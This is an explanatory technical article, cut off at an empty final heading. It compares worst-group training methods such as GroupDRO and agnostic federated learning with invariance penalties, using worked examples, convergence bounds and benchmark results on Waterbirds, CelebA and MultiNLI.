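# Training for the worst group: GroupDRO and agnostic federated learning compared with invariance penalties

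## Average risk, groups and distribution shift

Worst-group training and invariance penalties are two families of methods for building machine-learning models that stay accurate when the data change between training and use. Both respond to a weakness of ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training examples. A model can have a low average error and still fail on one kind of example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured such a failure on Waterbirds, a set of bird images they assembled for the purpose. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land. A standard image network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing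 would get about 50%.

The failure barely lowers average accuracy because the rare groups are so small. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that answers "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The 97.3% average also reflects these group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds in the test set, to have enough rare images to measure, and then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

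Newer models have the gap too. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested large pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on its skewed training set. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, classified 86.5% of the images correctly overall and 70.6% in its worst group, even though it was prompted to ignore the background. CLIP, an older image-and-text model, scored 60.0% and 31.5%. These gaps must come from the models' earlier training or from some groups being harder to classify. CLIP's overall accuracy is so low that its worst-group score is poor evidence about backgrounds in particular.

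### Loss, risk and the parts of a dataset

A *loss* measures how wrong a model is on one example. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss on a given distribution of examples, so the same model can have one risk on photographs taken at a lake and another on photographs taken in a forest. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Its justification assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

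A *group* is a labeled part of the data. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of label (waterbird or landbird) and attribute (water or land background). The people who define the groups already suspect which attribute might mislead the model. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

An *environment* is a dataset collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one year or one country. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels with two training environments. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in photographs from another, 90% do. Each environment contains both animals, so one can measure the association between background and label in each and see that it differs. One can't measure this association within the group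 "waterbirds on land", because every example there has the same label.

In federated learning, a *client* is a device or institution that keeps its own data. This literature uses "domain" as the general word for a source of data, and it can mean any of the three.

In mathematical terms each of these is a probability distribution, and a whole dataset is a mixture of them. The *mixture weights* are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that fix how much each part counts. If group g has distribution P_g and weight q_g, the mixture is

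P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m,

and the risk on the mixture is the same weighted average of the risks on the groups. For the Waterbirds training set the weights are about 0.730 (landbirds on land), 0.038 (landbirds on water), 0.220 (waterbirds on water) and 0.012 (waterbirds on land). ERM takes these weights as it finds them. Nothing guarantees that they fit the population on which somebody will later use the model.

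### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client adjusts the model on its own data and sends back only the update, and the server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of examples. Clients differ in the kind of data they hold as well as the amount, because each phone's data reflect one person's habits. Hospitals and banks also use federated learning, for medical records and fraud detection. Storing raw data locally is part of the standard definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), but some systems no longer do this. Daly, Xiao and colleagues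 (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe Google's new system for its Android keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data to secure server hardware where only pre-approved programs can read them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* means that the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. Sometimes only the proportions of the groups change. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, give the example of a model trained mainly on data from expensive phones, 70% of them used by technical users, while most phones in use are of other types and have overwhelmingly non-technical owners. This model can do badly even if nobody types any differently, because the mix of people has changed. They add that a phone's chance of taking part in training depends on whether it is online or charging,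 so the training proportions can be partly an artifact of the training process.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not change.

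The relation between a feature and the label can change as well. Green pasture predicts "cow" in most collections of photographs, but not in one where the cows are on a beach. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change at test time. A change in P(Y|X) itself is usually called *concept shift*.

Real datasets mix different kinds of distribution shift, as Waterbirds does. In its training set, 98% of images with a land background show a landbird, and 85% of those with a water background show a waterbird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background carries no information about the label. This is both a change in the proportions of four known groups and a change in how the background relates to the label. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts subpopulation shifts into four basic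 types and finds three in Waterbirds: the background correlates with the label, one background is more common than the other, and so is one kind of bird. The fourth type is an attribute that never occurs in training.

### Known groups in new proportions, and domains never seen

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, distinguish two settings. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also appears in the training data, and only the mixture weights differ. In *domain generalization*, the test domains are absent from training. Their tumor-detection dataset, Camelyon17, is an example of domain generalization. It has tissue slides from five hospitals, and the model must find tumors in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that they vary between hospitals mainly because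 of differences in staining.

Many problems involve both new domains and known groups. Another WILDS dataset, FMoW, asks a model to classify land use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the years are new but the regions are the same. In the example Koh and colleagues report, accuracy is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, which has far fewer images in the dataset.

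A second experiment by Roder and Schweighofer shows how much worst-group accuracy depends on having examples of each group in training. They deleted the two small groups from the Waterbirds training set, which make up 240 of its 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for GroupDRO, a method that trains for the worst group, and from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM. The difference between 27.6% and 33.4% is not much larger than the variation between runs, so it is not enough to conclude that GroupDRO is worse than ERM here. Reweighting cannot make up for the missing groups because the training set no longer has any examples of them.

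*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes the same distinction in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. In the two countries' photographs, 80% and 90% of cows are on pasture, so any mixture of the two sets has a share between 80% and 90%. Reaching a country where the share is 10% requires extrapolation, because it lies outside every such mixture.

Much therefore depends on how the data are grouped. If the same photographs are sorted by animal and background instead of by country, the country with 10% of its cows on pasture becomes a new mixture of known groups, provided that cows on grass look alike everywhere and so do cows on sand. But someone has to know to sort by background and then label it in every training image, whereas country labels are usually much easier to get.

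### Four recurring datasets

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, they placed 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. They also used two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. The spurious attribute is gender, because very few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so a model can label many pairs correctly by looking for negation.

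| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | male or female | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word or none | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) |

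Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a dataset divided into environments instead of groups. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit matches the label only 75% of the time. Each image is also colored red or green, and the color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

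Color thus predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, but much worse at test. With equal numbers of images from the two environments, a model that used only color would score 85% in training and 10% at test, while one that used only shape would score 75% in both. The ERM model of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, where chance is 50%. The construction is artificial, and few real correlations reverse so completely, but researchers know exactly which feature is spurious and how well a model could do without it.

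### Two strategies

One response is to protect the worst group. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, even if the other groups do slightly worse as a result. Agnostic federated learning applies the same idea to clients. The model may still use any feature that helps, including the background. This approach needs training examples from every group that matters and a group label for each example.

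The other response is to discard whatever varies between environments. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the model should ignore it and rely on shape, which is right 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) try to achieve this by adding a penalty to the training loss, and neither requires anyone to identify the spurious feature in advance. Ignoring color lowers training accuracy, because color predicts the training labels better than shape does. The approach relies on the assumption that relationships that are stable across the training environments will also hold in environments where no data has been collected.

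## How GroupDRO trains for the worst group

GroupDRO looks for the model whose highest group risk is as low as possible. Write R_g(θ) for the risk on group g of a model with parameters θ, and suppose there are m groups. The objective is

min over θ of max over q of [ q₁R₁(θ) + q₂R₂(θ) + … + q_mR_m(θ) ],

where q runs over all possible mixture weights. For each model, the inner maximum finds the mixture of groups on which that model has the highest risk. The outer minimum then selects the model for which this highest risk is lowest. The *uncertainty set* of a robust objective is the set of test distributions over which it takes the worst case, and GroupDRO's uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. For Waterbirds, that includes a test set with equal shares of the four groups, one with no waterbirds, and one that consists entirely of waterbirds on land.

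### Why the maximum falls on a single group

There are infinitely many mixtures, but we only need to check the m that put all the weight on one group. For a fixed model, the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If four groups have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, equal weights give an average of 0.425. Moving weight from any other group to the fourth raises the average, which reaches 0.9 when the fourth group has all the weight.

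In geometric terms, the possible weights form a simplex, which is a triangle for three groups and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner puts all the weight on one group. The mixture risk is a linear function of the weights, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. The objective is therefore the same as

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ).

If a model's risk is at most 0.3 on every group, it is also at most 0.3 on every mixture of those groups, including mixtures nobody anticipated.

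This holds for one model at a time. As training lowers the risk of the worst group, another group can become the worst, and at the best model two or more groups are often tied for the highest risk. Any division of the weight among tied groups gives the same maximum. Keeping the weights spread over several groups during training can therefore be useful, even though a single group always attains the maximum.

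The true risk for each group is unknown, so Sagawa and colleagues replace it with the average loss on that group's training examples. The loss substitutes for accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The model does not receive group labels as input, so it can classify test images without them. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) add privacy guarantees to this kind of training in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*. They identify its aim with John Rawls's max-min criterion, which favors the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off.

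### Mixtures of groups and balls around the data

GroupDRO is short for group distributionally robust optimization. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces distributionally robust optimization (DRO) back to work by Scarf in 1958. Most DRO uses a different uncertainty set from GroupDRO's, a ball that contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) describes the version based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Other versions use a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly one would have to reweight the examples.

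A divergence ball requires no group labels, but it includes many distributions that will never occur. For example, 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. A distribution that weights only those 56 images, equally, has a KL divergence of ln(4,795/56), or about 4.45, from the training data. A KL ball large enough to include it also includes the same distribution on any other 56 images. The worst case would then be something like the 56 blurriest or most badly labeled images, and the model would train for those. Sagawa and colleagues object more generally that large balls lead to overly pessimistic models, while very small ones act only as regularization.

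GroupDRO's uncertainty set includes the distribution that puts all the weight on the smallest group, but the set has few dimensions. With four groups, three numbers fix the mixture, while reweighting the images individually would take 4,794. Because only the mixture can vary, GroupDRO offers no protection when the examples within a group change. Chen and colleagues recover GroupDRO as a special case of an uncertainty set defined as a ball, using a variant of the Wasserstein distance that compares distributions on different spaces.

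Sagawa and colleagues credit the group version to Hu and colleagues (2018), who proposed it for shifts in label proportions, and to Oren and colleagues (2019), who used it in language modeling for shifts between sources of text. Sagawa and colleagues added a study of large neural networks that can fit every training example, and a new training algorithm.

### One training step

Oren and colleagues' algorithm picks out the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so they change the weights gradually instead. Training starts with equal weights, and each step has four parts:

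1. Pick a group g at random, each with equal probability, and draw one training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss on this example, by a step proportional to the group's new weight q_g.

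The weight update is easiest to follow when the losses of all groups are known at once. Take two groups with weights (0.5, 0.5), losses 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 1. Multiplying each weight by e^(step size × loss) gives 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.611 and 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.359. Dividing by their sum, 1.970, gives new weights of about (0.31, 0.69). If the losses stayed the same, the second weight would rise to 0.83 after another update and 0.92 after a third. With a step size of 0.01, going from 0.5 to 0.69 would take 100 updates.

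In actual training, the losses change. The second group's larger weight makes the model take larger steps on that group's examples, so the group's loss tends to fall and its weight grows more slowly. No weight reaches zero, so a group whose weight has become small can regain it when its loss rises.

The update is noisier when each step uses only one training example. In the case above, drawing from the second group changes the weights to (0.27, 0.73). Drawing from the first changes them to (0.55, 0.45), which is the wrong direction, because any positive loss raises the weight of the group drawn. Over many draws, the group with the higher loss still gains weight because its increases are larger.

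In practice, Sagawa and colleagues train on small batches of examples and use momentum, which carries part of each parameter step into the next. Training time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, because nearly all the computation in both goes into losses and gradients.

### What the convergence result guarantees

After T steps, take the average of all the parameter values that the algorithm has passed through. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group risk of this averaged model exceeds the lowest possible worst-group risk by at most

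2m √( 10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T )

in expectation. Here B_Θ limits the size of the parameters, B_∇ the size of the loss gradient and B_ℓ the loss itself. The bound shrinks as O(1/√T), so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that the loss at a point between two models is never higher than the straight line between their losses. This is true for logistic regression but not for neural networks. For neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the algorithm works well.

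Without convexity, theorists usually prove only that a method finds an approximately stationary point, where no small change in the parameters lowers the objective appreciably and no small change in the maximizing variables raises it appreciably. Khan and Xu (2026) give such a method in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*. Their conditions allow an objective that is linear in the maximizing variables, as GroupDRO's is in the group weights. In that case, with a smooth loss and N training examples, the method needs on the order of √N/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, where ε bounds the size of the gradients at the point it finds. A stationary point can still have a much higher worst-group risk than the best model.

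### When fixed weights would do the same job

A simpler method, *importance weighting*, is to choose the group weights once and minimize the weighted loss with any ordinary optimizer. Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is convex, and the set of models is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, then the GroupDRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed choice of weights.

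Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The larger loss is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both are 4/9, or about 0.44. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give a weighted loss whose minimum is also at θ = 2/3. Equal weights, the obvious guess, put the minimum at θ = 0.8, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. So there are weights that minimize the worst-group loss, but finding them amounts to solving the GroupDRO problem.

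Even with the right group weights, minimizing the weighted loss may not find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose two groups have losses θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 0.5. Equal weights are the right ones here, but they give every θ the same weighted loss, so an optimizer could return θ = 0, which has a loss of 1 on the second group.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the GroupDRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a dataset of two points and a single parameter. The GroupDRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. For any choice of weights, the weighted loss is lowest at one of two other models, θ₁ or θ₂, which both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

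This result would occur if, for example, θ₁ had losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, θ₂ had losses of 1 and 0, and the GroupDRO solution had a loss of 0.6 on both. The GroupDRO solution's weighted loss would then be 0.6 for any weights. But one of the points has a weight of at most 0.5, so the model that fails only on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore never selects the GroupDRO solution. This can't happen with convex losses, because the model halfway between θ₁ and θ₂ would have losses of at most 0.5 on both points.

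The counterexample concerns exact minimizers. Under some regularity conditions, some weights still make the GroupDRO solution a stationary point of the weighted loss, so gradient descent could in principle stop there, but it isn't guaranteed to. Practitioners usually weight each group by the inverse of its size. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this came close to matching GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on MultiNLI.

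### Reaching the same error with fewer examples

Sagawa and colleagues' bound has a factor of m in front, so their algorithm appears to need many examples when there are many groups. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of m²(log m)/ε² examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to choosing a group at random. Each group comes up in only one step out of m, so the analysis has to multiply its loss and gradient by m to make them correct on average. This makes the values much more variable, which increases the bound.

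Their simplest remedy is to draw one example from every group at each step and use the full update from the worked example. This needs on the order of m(log m)/ε² examples. No algorithm can do better than order m/ε², so a better one could remove only the log m factor. For four groups and an error of 0.1, with all other constants set to 1, Sagawa and colleagues' bound is about 153,000 examples and Zhang and colleagues' is about 38,000. Both are worst-case guarantees, and real training may need far fewer examples.

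Zhang and colleagues also give a version that uses one example per step. It picks group g with probability equal to the group's weight, q_g, so it does not have to rescale the model's gradient. Updating the weights is harder, because each step reveals the loss of only one group. Problems where the learner sees only the result of the option it chose are called bandit problems, and Zhang and colleagues use an existing algorithm for them, Exp3-IX. It divides one minus the observed loss by q_g + γ, where γ is a small constant. Dividing by q_g alone would be correct on average, but the result could be enormous for a group that the algorithm rarely picks. Adding γ removes these extreme values but introduces a slight bias.

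| Method | Examples per step | Choice of group | Examples needed for error ε (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | all equally likely | m²(log m)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, full update | m | every group | m(log m)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, bandit update | 1 | in proportion to q | m(log m)/ε² |
| Lower limit for any method | | | m/ε² |

Two earlier research groups had claimed similar improvements, but Zhang and colleagues found gaps in both analyses. One group, Haghtalab and colleagues (2022), reused the same examples for several steps. After the first step, the model has changed in response to those examples, so its loss on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk. They later changed their method.

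All these bounds assume a convex loss and an unlimited supply of examples from every group, but real datasets are fixed and their groups differ in size. Zhang and colleagues have a variant for this case, in which the error bound for a group with n_i examples is of order (1/n_min + 1/√n_i) log m, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. The bound is therefore tighter for groups with more data. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, it is about 0.15 for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 0.03 for the largest.

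Another variant deals with outlier groups. If one group is so noisy that no model can do well on it, the maximum risk depends on that group alone, and training does little to improve the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimize the average of the k highest group risks, which is equivalent to capping each group's weight at 1/k. With risks of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 2, the objective is 0.7, and lowering the second risk reduces it as much as lowering the first by the same amount.

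More specialized methods exist for linear regression with squared error. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves a series of ordinary least-squares problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of problems grows at most with the cube root of the number of groups, so eight times as many groups requires at most about twice as many problems. The paper also gives algorithms that move smoothly between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst group's loss.

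### How much data several distributions require

A related field of theory, multi-distribution learning, studies how many examples any method would need to find a good classifier for the worst of m distributions. This number depends on the *VC dimension* d of the set of classifiers, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is three.

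Learning a separate classifier for each distribution would take on the order of md/ε² examples. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm that learns one classifier for all of them from about (d + m)/ε² examples, which matches the best known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and m = 50, d + m is 1,050 and md is 50,000. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches nearly the same bound and concludes that learning from many distributions takes no more examples than learning from one. Earlier algorithms needed (d + m)/ε⁴ or (d + m)/ε² + md/ε.

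The result depends on two conditions that GroupDRO users rarely meet. The algorithm must be able to choose which distribution to sample next during training, so that it can collect more examples where the classifier is doing badly. It also outputs a randomized classifier, which picks one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each prediction. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that an algorithm that must output a single deterministic classifier from the original set can need many more examples.

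Choosing between models at random can also lower the worst-case expected loss. In the two-point example above, choosing θ₁ or θ₂ with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, compared with a worst-case loss of 0.6 for the best single model. But few people would want a medical classifier that chooses between models at random.

### Keeping the weights from collapsing

If the model cannot lower the worst group's loss quickly enough, the exponential update keeps raising that group's weight until it has nearly all the weight. The other groups then have little effect on training until one of them has a higher loss. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives an example from a task with nine groups, using a different reweighting rule based on Tsallis entropy. At an extreme setting, two groups together ended up with more than 94% of the weight and one had exactly zero. At the default setting, the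 two heaviest groups had about 25% each, and the other seven shared the remaining half.

One way to prevent this is to penalize uneven weights. Suppose the weights maximize the weighted loss minus α times their KL divergence from equal weights. Each group's weight is then proportional to exp(loss/α). For losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and α = 1, the weights are (0.31, 0.69), the same as after one step of the worked example. With the penalty, they stay at these values unless the losses change. A larger α keeps the weights closer to equal.

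In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained models on chest scans with a KL penalty. The first task was to detect COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, and each hospital was a group. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and averaged it over both classes and all four hospitals. The second task was to distinguish four diagnoses, and each combination of sex and diagnosis was a group. The smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans.

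| KL penalty α | COVID-19 detection, F1 | Four diagnoses, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GroupDRO) | 0.817 | 0.804 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.759 |
| 0.3 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| 1.0 | | 0.787 |

Johnny and colleagues recommend α = 0.5, but their results are weak evidence that the penalty helps. The scores go up and down with no clear trend, and the best ones beat plain GroupDRO by less than two points on validation sets of 308 and 155 scans. In the published formulas, the weight update leaves out the penalty, and the penalty does not depend on the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to their gradient. This means that α affects neither the weights nor the model, so either the code differs from the formulas or the differences in the table are chance variation between runs.

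Their setup also has a problem that a penalty would not necessarily solve. Each batch holds eight scans, and a group with no scan in the batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks. If the batches are random, only about one in twenty includes any of the five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma, and the group's weight shrinks in all the others. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by sampling every group equally often.

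### Learning how far the weights may move

People usually choose the strength of such a penalty by training a model for each of several values and keeping the one that does best on the worst group of a validation set. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, instead choose it during training. Their penalty is η/2 times the squared distance between the group weights and equal weights. For losses of 0.2 and 1.0, η = 2 gives weights of (0.3, 0.7), and any η below 0.8 puts all the weight on the second group.

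The optimization problem has two levels. The lower level trains the last layer of the network on the training data, for a given η. The upper level adjusts η and the rest of the network to minimize the worst-group loss on the validation data. A second version also protects against changes within a group. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each example to the point of highest loss within a radius, which the upper level learns for each group. This version builds on hierarchical DRO, an earlier method whose users have to tune the radius by hand.

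Shen and colleagues tested the methods on datasets in which the smallest or hardest group changes between training and test. In CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in the training and validation images, but all of them do in the test images. In a version of Colored MNIST, one group of digits is rotated 90 degrees in the validation and test sets. In CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not, the toxic comments that mention Black people never also mention white people in the training set but always do in the test set. The table gives worst-group and average accuracy in percent, over three runs.

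| Method | Colored MNIST, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average | CivilComments, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 71.3 / 72.7 | 59.2 / 92.7 | 34.8 / 87.8 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7 / 76.3 | 72.4 / 91.4 | 40.8 / 88.0 |
| Two-level, learned η, no radius | 73.9 / 74.8 | 77.0 / 90.1 | 57.9 / 79.1 |
| Two-level, η and radius from a grid | 73.7 / 75.0 | 82.1 / 90.4 | 57.9 / 78.0 |
| Two-level, learned η and radii | 74.2 / 76.9 | 82.8 / 90.1 | 57.4 / 78.5 |

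The gains over GroupDRO on CelebA and CivilComments are large, although average accuracy on CivilComments falls by about nine points. Learning η and the radii barely improves accuracy over a grid search, so its main benefit is to save training runs. Much of the improvement may come from the two-level method training most of the network on validation data, which in Colored MNIST already contain the rotated digits. CelebA is a fairer test in this respect, because its validation set has no blond men with glasses.

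Shen and colleagues left out the case GroupDRO was designed for, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. They report that existing methods already perform about equally well in that case and that further tuning brings no improvement.

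## Why worst-group training needs regularization

A large neural network can fit every example in its training set, and when it does, it minimizes both ERM's objective and GroupDRO's. Losses are never negative, so an average loss of zero means that the loss on every example, and therefore on every group, is also zero.

The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but the argument also holds for very small losses. A group's loss cannot exceed the average loss divided by the group's share of the data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so its loss is at most about 86 times the average. If the average training loss is 0.0001, no group's loss is above 0.0086.

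If such a model still fails on a small group at test time, the failure must be one of generalization. The risk on group g is the training loss on that group plus a generalization gap δ_g:

R_g(θ) = (training loss on group g) + δ_g(θ).

GroupDRO minimizes the largest training loss across groups. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the worst-group risk is roughly the largest gap between a group's training loss and its expected loss on new data, and the objective does nothing to reduce that gap.

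### Training with and without strong regularization

*Regularization* is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested its effect on two pretrained networks. They trained ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI.

They trained each network with ERM and with GroupDRO under up to three regimes. The standard regime used the usual settings and many epochs, or passes through the training data: 300 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. The second regime strengthened the ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to keep the parameters small. They raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet50, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third regime stopped training early, after one epoch for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

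| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, worst group / average | GroupDRO, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 / 97.3 | 76.9 / 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 95.7 | 84.6 / 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 / 93.8 | 86.0 / 93.2 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 / 94.8 | 41.1 / 94.7 |
| CelebA | strong ℓ2 penalty | 37.8 / 95.8 | 86.7 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 91.8 |
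| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 / 82.5 | 66.4 / 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

In the standard regime, every model reached at least 99% training accuracy on its worst group. On CelebA and MultiNLI, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on the test data, as the zero-loss argument predicts.

Regularization alone does not help the worst group. On the image datasets it made ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower, because a regularized model cannot fit every training example. Misclassifying the 56 waterbirds on land barely raises the average loss, which ERM minimizes, but it greatly raises the worst-group loss, which GroupDRO minimizes. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for GroupDRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so GroupDRO keeps most of its training accuracy on the test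 set.

The right kind of regularization depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of ℓ2 penalty on BERT, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty. Only early stopping helped on MultiNLI.

Waterbirds is a partial exception to this pattern. Without extra regularization, GroupDRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group and ERM reached 60.0%, although both fit the training set perfectly. Sampling error on these figures is only about two percentage points. The difference is consistent with the zero-loss argument, which shows that both models are optimal under both objectives. Many models fit the training data perfectly, and the two algorithms may find different ones.

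### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularization, models generalize worse on small groups than on large ones. For a GroupDRO model trained on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A guarantee that Shen and colleagues derive for their two-level version of GroupDRO also depends on the size of the smallest group.

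Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss. For a group with n_g examples, the objective becomes

min over θ of max over g of [ (training loss on group g) + C/√n_g ],

where C is a constant that they choose on validation data. The square root comes from standard generalization bounds, which shrink at this rate as the data grow.

The added term does not depend on the model, so if the objective were an average over groups, the term would raise every model's loss by the same amount and have no effect on training. When the objective is the maximum over groups, the term can change which group counts as the worst. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. If their training losses are 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, plain GroupDRO targets the largest group. With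 the adjustment, the losses become 0.37 and 0.23, so training targets the smallest group instead.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely changed. If C is too large, the adjustment overcompensates. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups did better but landbirds on land did worse.

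### Equal weights instead of a maximum

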